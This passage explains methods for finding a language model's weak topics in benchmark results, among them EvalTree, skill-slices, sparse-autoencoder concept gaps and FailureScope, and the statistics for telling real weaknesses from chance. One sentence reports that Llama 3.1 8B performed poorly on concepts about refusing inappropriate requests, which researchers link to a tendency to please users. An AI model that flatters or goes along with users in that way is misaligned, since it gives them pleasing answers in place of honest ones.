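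The checks show that the listed skills are relevant, but not that the lists are complete. A relevant skill can also be useless for finding a weakness, like "reading comprehension" in the prompt's example solution, which applies to nearly every written question. When a second model listed skills for the same items, its lists overlapped with the first model's less than the checkers agreed with each other, so each list probably leaves some skills out. The researchers correctly argue that random omissions would not distort a slice's accuracy, but a model may well omit the skills it finds hardest to recognise.

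Three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had overall accuracies within 0.4% of one another but differed widely on some slices. Gemini was on average 18% more accurate than the other two at computing molar mass, and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law. GPT-4o was 16.7% better than the others at identifying traffic signals. These are the largest gaps among hundreds of slices, so chance has probably exaggerated them. They still followed a pattern, with Gemini's relative strengths mostly in mathematics and science and its relative weaknesses nearly all in law.

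A wrong answer can count against a skill that didn't cause the error, as with the Pythagorean theorem, so the researchers also tested skills one at a time. They took the claims that end each step of a solution, such as which notes are on the staff, and turned them into short questions. They wrote 20 questions for each of 60 skills with low, medium and high accuracy, and collected five answers per question from each model. If a model's answers to a question contradict each other, at least one is wrong. Models contradicted themselves more often on skills with low slice accuracy (a correlation of −0.675), but the test doesn't detect mistakes that a model repeats in every answer.

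### Sending each item to the strongest model

If a skill profile describes something lasting about a model, it should help predict which model will get a new item right. Moayeri and colleagues tested this by routing, which means sending each item to the model that looks strongest on its skills. For item $i$ with skills $K_i$, they calculated a score for each model $m$:

$$R_m(i) = \frac{\sum_{s \in K_i} A_m(s)/n_s}{\sum_{s \in K_i} 1/n_s}$$

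Here $A_m(s)$ is the model's accuracy on the slice for skill $s$, excluding item $i$, and $n_s$ is the number of items in the slice. Dividing by $n_s$ gives narrow skills more weight than broad ones. Suppose an item needs "algebra" (1,000 items) and "solving inequalities" (100 items). A model that scores 80% on the first and 50% on the second gets 52.7%, close to its result on the narrower skill.

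Routing raised accuracy across the 12 datasets by about 3 points over using any single model. On MMLU-Pro, routing reached 62.9%, while the three models alone scored between 56.1% and 59.5%. This is stronger evidence than the gaps themselves that the profiles are real, because each item was excluded from the accuracies used to route it.

A tougher comparison is with picking the best model for each dataset, regardless of skills. Routing by skill beat that choice on five of the 12 datasets and lost on seven. Weighted by dataset size, its advantage was about 1.4 points, most of which came from MMLU-Pro. So roughly half of the 3-point gain could be had by knowing only which benchmark each item came from. The rest is modest, but it came from a simple rule that ignores item difficulty and how skills combine.

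The researchers also found that a model's accuracy by skill on MMLU-Pro tracked its accuracy by skill on the benchmarks with images, with a correlation of at least 0.79 for all three models. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because some skills are hard for every model in every format, and that alone would produce a high correlation.

### EvalTree's capability trees

EvalTree, the method that produced the trigonometry score for GPT-4o mini, divides a benchmark into topics of varying breadth. Zeng and colleagues build a tree in four stages. The root contains the whole benchmark, the branches contain progressively narrower groups of items, and each leaf is a single item.

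In the first stage, annotation, GPT-4o mini reads an item with its correct solution and writes a phrase naming the skill the item requires, without mentioning the question's details. The second stage turns each phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so phrases with similar meanings get similar lists.

The third stage sorts the embeddings into clusters with K-means, a standard algorithm that groups points around a chosen number of centres. EvalTree tries every number of clusters from 2 to 10 and keeps the one with the best average silhouette score. For a single item, the silhouette is

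$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

where $a_i$ is the item's average distance to the other members of its own cluster and $b_i$ is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Scores near 1 mean tight, well-separated clusters, while scores near 0 mean that the clusters run into each other. Each cluster becomes a branch, and the procedure repeats inside it until no division gets a positive score.

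In the fourth stage, GPT-4o mini names the branches from the bottom up by summarising the names of the groups below. Each item ends up in one place, so the groups at any one level don't overlap. The drawback is that the triangle question has to go either with right triangles or with quadratics.

### How EvalTree extracts weaknesses

The user sets a threshold $\tau$, an accuracy below which a group counts as weak. For a group with $n$ items and $k$ correct answers, a binomial test calculates how likely $k$ or fewer correct answers would be if the model's true accuracy were exactly $\tau$:

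$$P(X \le k) = \sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, \tau^{j} (1-\tau)^{n-j}$$

A group passes the test if its p-value is below 0.05, which means its accuracy is significantly below the threshold. EvalTree starts at the root and reports a group as a weakness if the group has at least 5 items and passes the test, and if every direct subgroup with at least 20 items also passes. Otherwise it moves down to the subgroups. It does not search further inside a group it has reported.

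The condition on subgroups limits how broad a reported topic can be. Suppose $\tau$ is 40% and a model gets 30 of 100 algebra items right. At 40% accuracy, the probability of 30 or fewer correct answers is about 0.025, so algebra passes the test. But the model got 22 of 40 items right in basic arithmetic and 8 of 60 in abstract algebra. Arithmetic fails the test because 55% is above the threshold, so EvalTree doesn't report "algebra" and tests abstract algebra in the same way.

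With $\tau$ at 40%, a group of five can never pass the test, since even five wrong answers have a probability of 0.078. A group of six passes only if the model gets every item wrong. The rule also ignores subgroups of fewer than 20 items, so a reported weakness could contain a subgroup of 19 items that the model answered correctly. The researchers run the test on many groups without correcting for the number of tests, and suggest adjusting $\tau$ instead.

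### A test with planted weaknesses

Nobody knows a real model's complete list of weaknesses, so nobody can check whether a method has found all of them. Zeng and colleagues got around this by inventing a model. They wrote down ten weaknesses for MATH, some broad and some narrow, such as geometric probability and Vieta's formulas, which relate a polynomial's roots to its coefficients. They then generated random results in which an item that tests $m$ of the ten weaknesses has the following chance of a correct answer:

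$$P(\text{correct}) = p \times d^{m}$$

With $p = 0.7$ and $d = 0.2$, the model has a 70% chance of answering an item correctly if the item tests none of the weaknesses, 14% if it tests one, and 2.8% if it tests two.

The EvalTree paper compares its method with two earlier ones, TextDiff and QualEval. It adapted TextDiff from a tool for describing how two sets of texts differ. GPT-4o reads 50 items that the evaluated model failed and 50 that it got right, then proposes 20 weaknesses, and the method keeps those with the lowest accuracy. In QualEval, a language model condenses the whole benchmark into 20 capabilities and rates how relevant each is to each item. An optimisation step then assigns every item to exactly two capabilities, and those with the lowest accuracy become the weaknesses.

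The comparison uses precision and recall. Precision is the average share of a reported weakness's items that test some planted weakness, so it falls when the reported weakness is too broad. Recall is the average share of a planted weakness's items that the reported weaknesses cover. F1 combines the two as a harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low. With ten reported weaknesses and $d = 0.2$, the results were:

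| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextDiff | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| QualEval | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| EvalTree | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

QualEval covers almost every planted weakness because its topics are so broad. When the planted weakness was Vieta's formulas, EvalTree reported "relationships among polynomial expressions and their roots using Vieta's formulas", while QualEval reported "solving linear, polynomial, and quadratic equations". A developer who collected problems based on QualEval's description would include many that the imaginary model could already solve. EvalTree's F1 was higher than the best F1 of the other methods for most numbers of reported weaknesses, and a check on a separate set of items gave similar results.

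The test favours EvalTree somewhat. The planted weaknesses are phrases that describe skills, which is what EvalTree looks for, and GPT-4o mini matched the items to them. A real weakness might depend on something else, such as question length. The researchers also had to write their own version of QualEval because the original code was not available. However, their TextDiff had an unfair advantage because it matched items to weaknesses with the same procedure as the test.

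Broad topics cause the same problem with a real model. One of the ten weakest capabilities QualEval found for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, was "employing logical reasoning and problem-solving strategies". The model scored 48.9% on the matching held-out items and 48.7% on the whole held-out set, so the topic described mathematics in general rather than a particular weakness. EvalTree's ten weakest capabilities included polynomial equations with complex roots, where the model scored 16.7%.

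EvalTree is also cheaper than TextDiff and QualEval. It calls the language model once per item and once per group, no matter how many weaknesses the user wants. Finding 20 weaknesses on MATH cost about 20 times as much with TextDiff and about 8 times as much with QualEval.

### Concepts inside the model

The Competency Gaps method of Bohacek and colleagues draws topics from a model's internal activity instead of from the questions. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild that activity from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. Another language model labels each feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly. The dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B has about 65,000 features, with labels such as "Cooking time durations in recipe instructions".

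For each item $i$ and concept $c$, the method averages the concept's activation over the words and word fragments of the item, so that long items don't dominate. Call this average $a_{c,i}$. The coverage of concept $c$ in a benchmark is its total activation divided by the average total for all $K$ concepts in the dictionary:

$$\text{coverage}(c) = \frac{\sum_i a_{c,i}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c'} \sum_i a_{c',i}}$$

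A value of 1 means that the benchmark covers the concept as much as it covers concepts on average. The model's performance on the concept is a weighted average of its item scores:

$$\text{performance}_m(c) = \frac{\sum_i x_{m,i}\, a_{c,i}}{\sum_i a_{c,i}}$$

If every activation were either 1 or 0, this measure would be ordinary topic accuracy. Because activations vary, each item belongs to every concept to some degree, and a few items with high activations can decide the result. For example, if three items have activations of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, a model that fails only the first scores 20%, while its unweighted accuracy is 67%.

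The two formulas separate gaps in a benchmark's coverage from gaps in a model's capability, which a plain topic score mixes up. The coverage formula needs no marked answers, while a capability gap can't be seen in a topic that the benchmark barely tests. On a suite of ten benchmarks, the method found 314 concepts, about 1% of the total, with virtually no coverage. Tests on further benchmarks found that SWE-Bench, a widely used set of real software repair tasks, covers compilers and computer security very little. This is unsurprising, since none of the twelve software projects it draws on is a compiler or a security tool. A good SWE-Bench score is therefore weak evidence of a model's ability to work on either.

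The capability gaps are harder to interpret. Some of the concepts on which Llama 3.1 8B performed worst concern refusing inappropriate requests and setting boundaries, which the researchers connect to a tendency to please users. But closely related concepts, such as keeping professional boundaries in roleplay, were among the least covered in the same ten benchmarks. The method averages performance only over the benchmarks in which a concept appears, so the score for a rarely tested concept may come from a handful of items about something else. For instance, image editing came out as a weakness because text about editing software activated the concept, even though the model can't process images.

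Bohacek and colleagues repeated the analysis 100 times, dropping a random 20% of the items each time, and found the scores stable, with a standard deviation of 0.014 for performance and 0.025 for coverage. The feature dictionary of a different model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, gave similar broad themes but not the same concepts. A theme that appears with both dictionaries is therefore more trustworthy than any single label.

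The method has substantial limits. It can't detect a concept that the model doesn't represent, and complete ignorance of a concept is arguably the most serious gap. It doesn't adjust for difficulty, so a concept can score low because it appears in the hardest items. Most concepts are also irrelevant to any given benchmark, so someone has to filter the results. A language model rated between 4.9% and 34.5% of Llama's concepts as relevant, depending on the benchmark. The method adds only a few per cent to the computation needed to run an 8-billion-parameter model on the items.

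### Grouping items by which models fail them

Subjects, skills and concepts all describe an item's content. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) instead groups items mainly by which models fail them. Its single-question data consist of 2,664 items from six benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and two sets of programming problems, with results for 18 models. Saban kept the 1,253 items that at least one of four recent commercial models got wrong.

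Each item gets a list of 18 numbers that records which models passed it, and an embedding of its text. After scaling both lists to the same length, Saban joins them with a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$z_i = \left[\, \alpha\, z_i^{\text{text}} \;,\; (1-\alpha)\, z_i^{\text{results}} \,\right]$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ uses only the results, and $\alpha = 1$ only the text. A clustering algorithm then finds dense groups of similar items and labels the rest as noise. GPT-5.4 names each group based on its five most typical members.

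Varying $\alpha$ compares grouping by failure with grouping by meaning:

| $\alpha$ | Silhouette | Groups | Groups that span benchmarks | Items left as noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (results only) | 0.21 | 16 | 81.2% | 20.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.119 | 25 | 86.7% | 3.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 14 | 78.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 12 | 66.7% | 26.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.08 | 8 | 25.0% | 16.4% |
| 1 (text only) | 0.09 | 15 | 40.0% | 45.2% |

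Grouping items by text alone left almost half of them ungrouped, and most of the resulting groups stayed within one benchmark. Groups based mainly on results often crossed benchmarks, for example by combining general-knowledge questions from MMLU with programming problems. Saban concludes that which models fail an item is a better guide to organising failures than the item's text.

That is plausible, but the table isn't enough to confirm it. Saban attributes the choice of $\alpha = 0.1$ to the silhouette score, yet that setting has a lower silhouette than 0, 0.3 or 0.5. Its advantage is that it produces more groups and leaves few items out. The silhouettes are also not strictly comparable, because each $\alpha$ changes how distance is measured.

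Missing data is a bigger concern. Twelve of the 18 models had no results on three of the benchmarks, which left 55.2% of the table empty, and Saban filled each gap with the model's average. All items from those three benchmarks therefore share the same twelve numbers, which makes them more likely to be grouped together whether or not models fail them for similar reasons. In a permutation test, Saban shuffled each model's results across items 1,000 times and never got a silhouette score as high as the real one. But the shuffling would also break up the shared filler values, so the test can't show whether the groups come from those values or from similar failures.

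The better evidence comes from testing the groups on models that were not used to build them. Saban left out one model at a time, built the groups from the other 17, and used a small sample of items to estimate which groups the left-out model was worst at. Kendall's rank correlation between the estimated and true rankings, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.81 with 50 items spread over the groups, 0.64 with 50 items spread evenly over the benchmarks, and 0.34 with 50 random items. With 100 items, the correlation was 0.74 for groups and 0.76 for benchmarks, so the advantage was gone. The groups therefore save effort when a developer can run only a few dozen questions.

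Failure patterns also carry over from one model to another. Copying the results of the most similar known model gave an AUC of 0.88 for predicting which groups a new model would fail. The AUC is the chance that a group the model fails gets a higher predicted risk than a group it passes, so guessing would give 0.5. A majority vote of the known models reached 0.74, which suggests that much of the success comes from some items being hard for all models.

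The method can't separate the causes of failure on items that every model fails, because those items have nearly the same failure pattern. Saban counts 836 such items among the 1,253. These 836 make up nearly a third of the original 2,664, which is surprisingly many for benchmarks as easy as GSM8K and MMLU now are, so marking errors or faulty questions may explain part of the total.

Two models can also fail the same item for different reasons. One might use the wrong theorem in the triangle question and another might make an algebra mistake, but both get a 0. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out that embeddings of question text tend to group failures by subject and so mix different kinds of error. Their system, *ProbeLLM*, generates new questions to find a model's weaknesses. It has a language model describe how each wrong answer differs from the correct one, then clusters the failures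 using both the question and this description.

Huang and colleagues then work out where a weakness ends by comparing failures at the edge of each cluster with the most similar questions that the model got right. This distinguishes a model that fails at geometry from one that fails at geometry only when it has to solve a quadratic. The comparison needs the model's written answers, which evaluators publish less often than scores.

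### What the methods need, cost and miss

| Division | Needs | Main cost | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' labels | Results for each item | Labelling by people | Skills that cut across subjects |
| FLAME (Islam and colleagues) | Textbooks, an expert, two strong models | Writing and checking questions | Skills that run across chapters |
| Skill-slices (Moayeri and colleagues) | Item text, results, a strong model | A full worked solution per item | Skills that the strong model doesn't name |
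| EvalTree (Zeng and colleagues) | Items with solutions, results | A short phrase per item | An item's other skills |
| Competency Gaps (Bohacek and colleagues) | A model's internal activity and a feature dictionary | A few per cent more computation | Concepts that the model lacks |
| FailureScope (Saban) | Results from many models on the same items | Running the models, unless results are public | Weaknesses that only the new model has |

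If a developer keeps a commercial model's internals private, an outside evaluator can use everything in the table except a feature dictionary trained on that model. The evaluator can borrow a dictionary from an open model, but its concepts then describe how the open model represents the questions. FailureScope takes the least work when others have already published item-by-item results, and Saban took the results for twelve models from an archived public leaderboard.

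The methods also differ in whether two models' profiles are comparable. Labels from authors, textbooks, skill-slices and EvalTree stay the same for every model, so a reader can compare models topic by topic. Competency Gaps gives each model its own concepts unless all the models share one dictionary. FailureScope's groups can change whenever someone adds a model, so it is a poor choice for tracking progress over several years.

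For a developer with one model and one benchmark, EvalTree is probably the best place to start, because it needs little data and adjusts the breadth of its topics automatically. It finds skills the model may be weak in, and new questions on each of those skills are a better check than dividing the same items again. Moayeri and colleagues suggest this order for their own method, using the slices to find low-scoring skills and then testing only those skills, with short questions on one skill at a time, because such questions need many more calls to a model.

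## Telling a weak topic from chance

Dividing a benchmark into topics leaves only a few questions in each, so each topic's score depends partly on luck. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of similar questions. A developer who wonders whether a model is weak at trigonometry cares about that population, because users will rarely ask the exact questions in the benchmark.

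### The error in a topic score

Suppose a model would get a share $p$ of the whole population right. Each question is then like the toss of a weighted coin, with variance $p(1-p)$, and the average of $n$ independent tosses has a variance $n$ times smaller. The square root of that variance is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between a measured score and the true one:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

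Because $n$ is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. Evaluators don't know $p$, so they use the measured score instead. The usual 95% confidence interval is that score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Here is that interval for a model that gets 72% of a slice right, next to one that works better on small slices.

| Items in the slice | Standard error | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
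|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9.0 points | 54.4% to 89.6% | 52.4% to 85.7% |
| 100 | 4.5 points | 63.2% to 80.8% | 62.5% to 79.9% |
| 400 | 2.2 points | 67.6% to 76.4% | 67.4% to 76.2% |
| 1,500 | 1.2 points | 69.7% to 74.3% | 69.7% to 74.2% |

The difference between two topic scores is less certain than either score alone, because both have sampling error. If each topic has 100 items and a score near 70%, each score has a standard error of about 4.6 points, and the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{4.6^2 + 4.6^2} = 6.5$ points. The gap has to reach about 13 points, or two standard errors, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

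The usual interval assumes that errors follow a normal curve, which is a poor assumption for small slices. If a model gets all ten questions in a slice wrong, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations with a known true accuracy and found that at 100 items the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. They argue that even a large benchmark has this problem if evaluators report results by subset, because they have to treat each subset separately. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, for example, had about 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three.

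Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which for a measured score $\hat p$ and $z = 1.96$ is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For zero right out of ten, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 28%, a much more sensible range for ten failures. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also recommends Wilson intervals, based on simulations of evaluations with fewer than 100 items. In the same simulations, bootstrap intervals, which estimate the error by resampling the existing results many times, were too narrow in nearly every setting. The paper's software gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

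### New questions and new runs

A model can also answer the same question differently each time, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 announcement from NIST, the US standards agency, therefore distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, so the only uncertainty comes from variation between runs. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions, so the choice of questions adds uncertainty. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

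Miller gives the formula that combines the two sources. Let $x_i$ be the model's chance of answering question $i$ correctly. If an evaluator runs each of $n$ questions $K$ times, the variance of the score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathrm{E}[x_i(1-x_i)]}{K}\right)$$

Repeated runs reduce the error from randomness in a model's answers, but not the error from the choice of questions. Suppose two models have a true accuracy of 70%. One always gets the same 70% of questions right, while the other has a 70% chance on every question. On one run of 100 questions, both have a standard error of 4.6 points. After ten runs, the second model's error falls to 1.4 points, while the first model's is still 4.6 because every run gives the same result. Real models fall somewhere in between. In Miller's example, where the chances of a correct answer are spread evenly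 from 0 to 1 across questions, two runs cut the variance by a third compared with one run, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

If a developer reruns a benchmark and gets 60% in geometry again, the score is repeatable on those questions, but other geometry questions might still give 70%. The formula also shows that a new question reduces the variance at least as much as another run of an old one. With a fixed budget and the same cost for each answer, reruns are therefore mainly useful when there are no more questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to balance the number of items and runs against their budget, but doesn't give a rule for doing so.

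Setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it always gives its most likely answer, makes the scores look more stable than they are. Miller advises against it unless the aim is to study the model at that setting. If the model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, a single run has the same variance with or without this setting. But at temperature zero, all of that variance comes from the choice of questions, so rerunning the same questions can't reduce it.

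All these formulas assume the questions are independent. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may fail them all. On DROP, a test of this kind, Miller found that the standard error was 1.34 points after accounting for the shared passages, compared with 0.44 points when the questions were treated as independent. In the worst case, a slice of 100 questions about ten passages gives no more information than ten independent questions, and at 70% accuracy its standard error is 14.5 points.

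### The worst of 57 topics

Imagine a model with a true accuracy of exactly 70% in each of 57 topics, the number of subjects in MMLU, and a test with 100 items per topic. Each topic score has a standard error of 4.6 points, so most scores will be between 65% and 75%. But with 57 scores, a few will be unlucky. The expected value of the lowest of $T$ independent scores is roughly

$$p - c_T \cdot SE$$

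where $c_T$ is about 1.35 for 7 topics, 2.30 for 57 and 3.04 for 500. For 57 topics this gives $70 - 2.30 \times 4.6 \approx 59\%$. The best topic will be at about 80%. The developer sees a gap of some twenty points between the model's best and worst subjects, and none of it is real.

If the developer tests the worst topic again on 100 new items, the expected score is 70%, because the true accuracy hasn't changed. The model then seems to have improved by more than ten points without any further training. If the developer had trained it on that topic between the two tests, they would attribute the gain to the training, even if the training had no effect.

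This is regression to the mean. A score picked for being extreme is usually extreme partly by luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to a new test. Picking several topics makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it. The ten lowest of the 57 topics would average about 63% at first and about 70% on fresh items. Scores on the best topics fall for the same reason, so a developer who trained on the weak topics might also conclude that the training had damaged the strong ones.

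A quick check shows whether a topic profile contains anything besides luck. The variance of the observed topic scores is roughly the variance of the true accuracies plus the variance due to chance:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{true}} \approx \sigma^2_{\text{observed}} - \overline{SE^2}$$

In the example, the observed scores would have a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, which chance fully explains. GPT-3 averaged 43.9% on MMLU, and with 100 questions per subject, chance alone would spread its subject scores from about 33% to 55%. The actual scores included 26% and 69%, so much of the spread came from real differences in the model's ability or the difficulty of the questions.

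### Correcting for many tests

Testing each topic separately at the 5% level doesn't help much. For 100 items and a reference accuracy of 70%, the test flags any topic with 61 or fewer correct answers, because a model at 70% scores that low only 3.4% of the time. If the model's true accuracy is 70% on all 57 topics, the test still flags about two of them on average and has an 86% chance of flagging at least one.

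The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level $\alpha$ by the number of tests $T$, and flags topic $t$ only if its p-value satisfies

$$p_t \le \frac{\alpha}{T}$$

With 57 topics, the limit is $0.05/57 = 0.00088$, and the test flags a topic only if the model answers 54 or fewer questions correctly. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, but the test then misses most real weaknesses. If a topic's true accuracy is 60%, the uncorrected test flags it 62% of the time and the corrected test only 13% of the time.

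The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged topics. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{T}\,q$$

and flags the $k$ topics with the smallest p-values. Suppose the five smallest are 0.0002, 0.0009, 0.0020, 0.0030 and 0.0200, and the rest are above 0.05. With $q = 5\%$, the limits for the first five are 0.0009, 0.0018, 0.0026, 0.0035 and 0.0044, so the procedure flags four topics. Bonferroni flags only the first, because 0.0009 is just above its limit of 0.00088.

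Controlling the false discovery rate is usually better for choosing training data. One false alarm among ten flagged topics wastes a tenth of the new data, which is tolerable, while a missed weakness stays in the model. A developer who wants to state publicly that a model is weak in a particular subject should use the stricter test.

Arawjo warns that the Bonferroni correction is needlessly strict when many comparisons use the same items, as when an evaluator compares eight models on one test set, and recommends methods that account for the overlap. When topics share no items, the correction is barely stricter than it needs to be. Skill-slices overlap because they put one question under several skills, so the warning applies to them.

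EvalTree makes no such correction, and Zeng and colleagues leave any adjustment to the user's choice of the accuracy threshold $\tau$. How much this matters depends on $\tau$. If a model's true accuracy is 70% everywhere and $\tau$ is also 70%, the test flags a group of 20 items when the model gets ten or fewer right, which happens by chance 4.8% of the time. A tree with a hundred such groups would produce about five false weaknesses, each with a measured accuracy of 50% or less. If $\tau$ is 40%, the test flags a group of 20 only when the model gets three or fewer right, and a model with a true accuracy of 70% has less than one chance in a million of scoring that low.

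So the list is mostly trustworthy when $\tau$ is far below the model's usual accuracy, though it will miss moderate weaknesses. If $\tau$ is close to the average, the listed weaknesses are better treated as candidates. Zeng and colleagues also checked their results on questions not used to build the tree. They placed each new question in the group with the most similar skill description, and accuracy in the reported weak groups was generally below $\tau$. This is good evidence for the weaknesses as a group, but the average could hide a few false ones.

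### Fresh items and paired comparisons

The most reliable way to guard against chance is to find weak topics with one set of questions and measure them with another. Bad luck on the first set doesn't affect the score on the second, so the developer can use that score without adjusting it.

Confirming only the shortlisted topics also takes fewer new questions than retesting every topic. Suppose a first pass over 57 topics produces a shortlist of five, and the developer writes 400 new questions for each. Only five tests remain, so the Bonferroni limit is 0.01 instead of 0.00088. A topic with a true accuracy of 60% will now score significantly below 70% about 97% of the time, compared with 13% in the first pass. This takes 2,000 new questions, whereas 400 for every topic would take 22,800.

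When the question is whether one model is weaker than another on a topic, both should answer the same items. Suppose model A gets 70 of 100 geometry questions right and model B gets 60. Treating the two scores as separate samples gives a standard error of 6.7 points for the difference, and an interval from −3 to 23 points. But the models agree on most questions. They both get 55 right and 25 wrong, A alone gets 15 right, and B alone gets 5 right. Only the 20 disagreements carry information about which model is better. Miller recommends calculating the standard error from the differences $d_i$ between the two models' scores on each item:

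$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(d)}{n}}$$

This gives 4.4 points, and the interval becomes 1 to 19 points, which excludes zero. The interval is narrower because questions that are easy for both models or hard for both no longer add noise. For small pass/fail tests, Arawjo recommends McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that one model passes and the other fails, and the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one to each of the two disagreement counts and two to the number of items. Here the Bonett–Price interval is also about 1 to 19 points.

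Paired comparisons are also the natural way to compare a model before and after training, but only on held-out questions. The questions that put a topic on the list of weak topics include some that the old model failed by bad luck. Even a useless change to the model alters some of its answers, which tends to raise the score on those questions.

### Pulling small slices toward the average

Partial pooling starts from the idea that a topic score is less believable the further it is from the model's other scores and the fewer items it rests on. The estimate for a topic is a compromise between its own score and the overall average $\bar A$:

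$$\hat\theta_t = B_t\,A(S_t) + (1 - B_t)\,\bar A, \qquad B_t = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \bar A(1-\bar A)/n_t}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true accuracies across topics, and $n_t$ is the number of items in topic $t$. The weight $B_t$ is close to 1 for a topic with many items and close to 0 for one with very few.

Take a model with an average of 70% whose topic scores, on 100 items each, have a standard deviation of 11 points. The variance due to chance is about 21, so the true variance is about $121 - 21 = 100$ and $\sigma$ is 10 points. Another topic has only 25 items, and the model gets 12 of them right, or 48%. The chance variance for 25 items is $0.21/25 = 0.0084$, so

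$$B = \frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.0084} = 0.54, \qquad \hat\theta = 0.54 \times 48 + 0.46 \times 70 \approx 58\%$$

If the same 48% came from 400 items, $B$ would be 0.95 and the estimate would be 49%. The small topic is probably weak, but by about 12 points instead of 22.

In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) describe software from the UK AI Security Institute that does this on several levels at once, with questions grouped into subdomains and subdomains into domains. A low score on one reasoning test lowers the estimate for other reasoning tests, which is more sensible than pulling every estimate toward one overall average. They say the software gives stable estimates from fewer than 20 results per evaluation, while conventional tests need at least 20 to 30 per group.

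According to Luettgau and colleagues, such models need no separate correction for multiple comparisons because they estimate all topics together. This works well in the worst-of-57 example, where the scores vary no more than expected by chance, so the estimated $\sigma$ is close to zero and the estimate for every topic ends up near 70%. But the method assumes that the true accuracies scatter around the average in a regular way. If a model is average in 56 topics and very weak in one, pooling will make that one look better than it is, especially if it has few items. A developer looking for rare, severe weaknesses should also look at the raw scores and write more questions for any small topic at the bottom.

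*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example with one small task and two larger ones, in which a bootstrap interval missed a real difference between two models because the small task was so noisy. Pooling dampened that noise. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared four methods on a test of AI agents and found the pooled estimates the most stable when data was scarce. That paper promotes the same HiBayES software, so its support is not fully independent.

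In an analysis of 22 frontier AI models, NIST used a related kind of statistical model to get narrower intervals on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but this required more assumptions about the data. *DEPART* (2026) applies the idea to scores by language, where many combinations of language and benchmark have only one result. It separates the variation due to a language in general from the variation due to how a particular model handles it. The same split would be useful for topics, because only the second part is a weakness of the model.

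### How many items it takes to rank weaknesses

In the FailureScope sampling experiment, Saban used a small sample of items to estimate which failure groups a left-out model was worst at. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between the estimated and true rankings for samples of 10 to 500 items and four ways of choosing them.

| Items | Random | Spread over benchmarks | Most uncertain items | Spread over failure groups |
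|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| 25 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 250 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 500 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

A correlation of 0.81 means that about 90% of pairs of groups are in the right order, and 0.34 means about 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. Random sampling needs 500 items to match 50 items spread over the failure groups. Spreading items this way no longer beats the other two methods at 100 items, and it does worse than they do at 500.

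The correlation of 0.81 is probably somewhat high by chance. Its 95% interval is 0.68 to 0.94, which overlaps the interval of 0.55 to 0.73 for items spread over benchmarks. The correlation also drops to 0.74 when the sample doubles, and more data shouldn't make a ranking worse. The method is supposed to take at least three items from each group, or 75 items for 25 groups, so at 50 items either the rule didn't hold or the experiment used smaller sets of groups.

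The ranking was also fairly easy, because the groups differed enormously. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed 2% of the items in a scientific reasoning group and 96% of those in a group on writing Python functions, and a handful of items is enough to tell those apart. Smaller gaps take far more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ between two topics with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the 5% level, each topic needs about

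$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{\delta^2}$$

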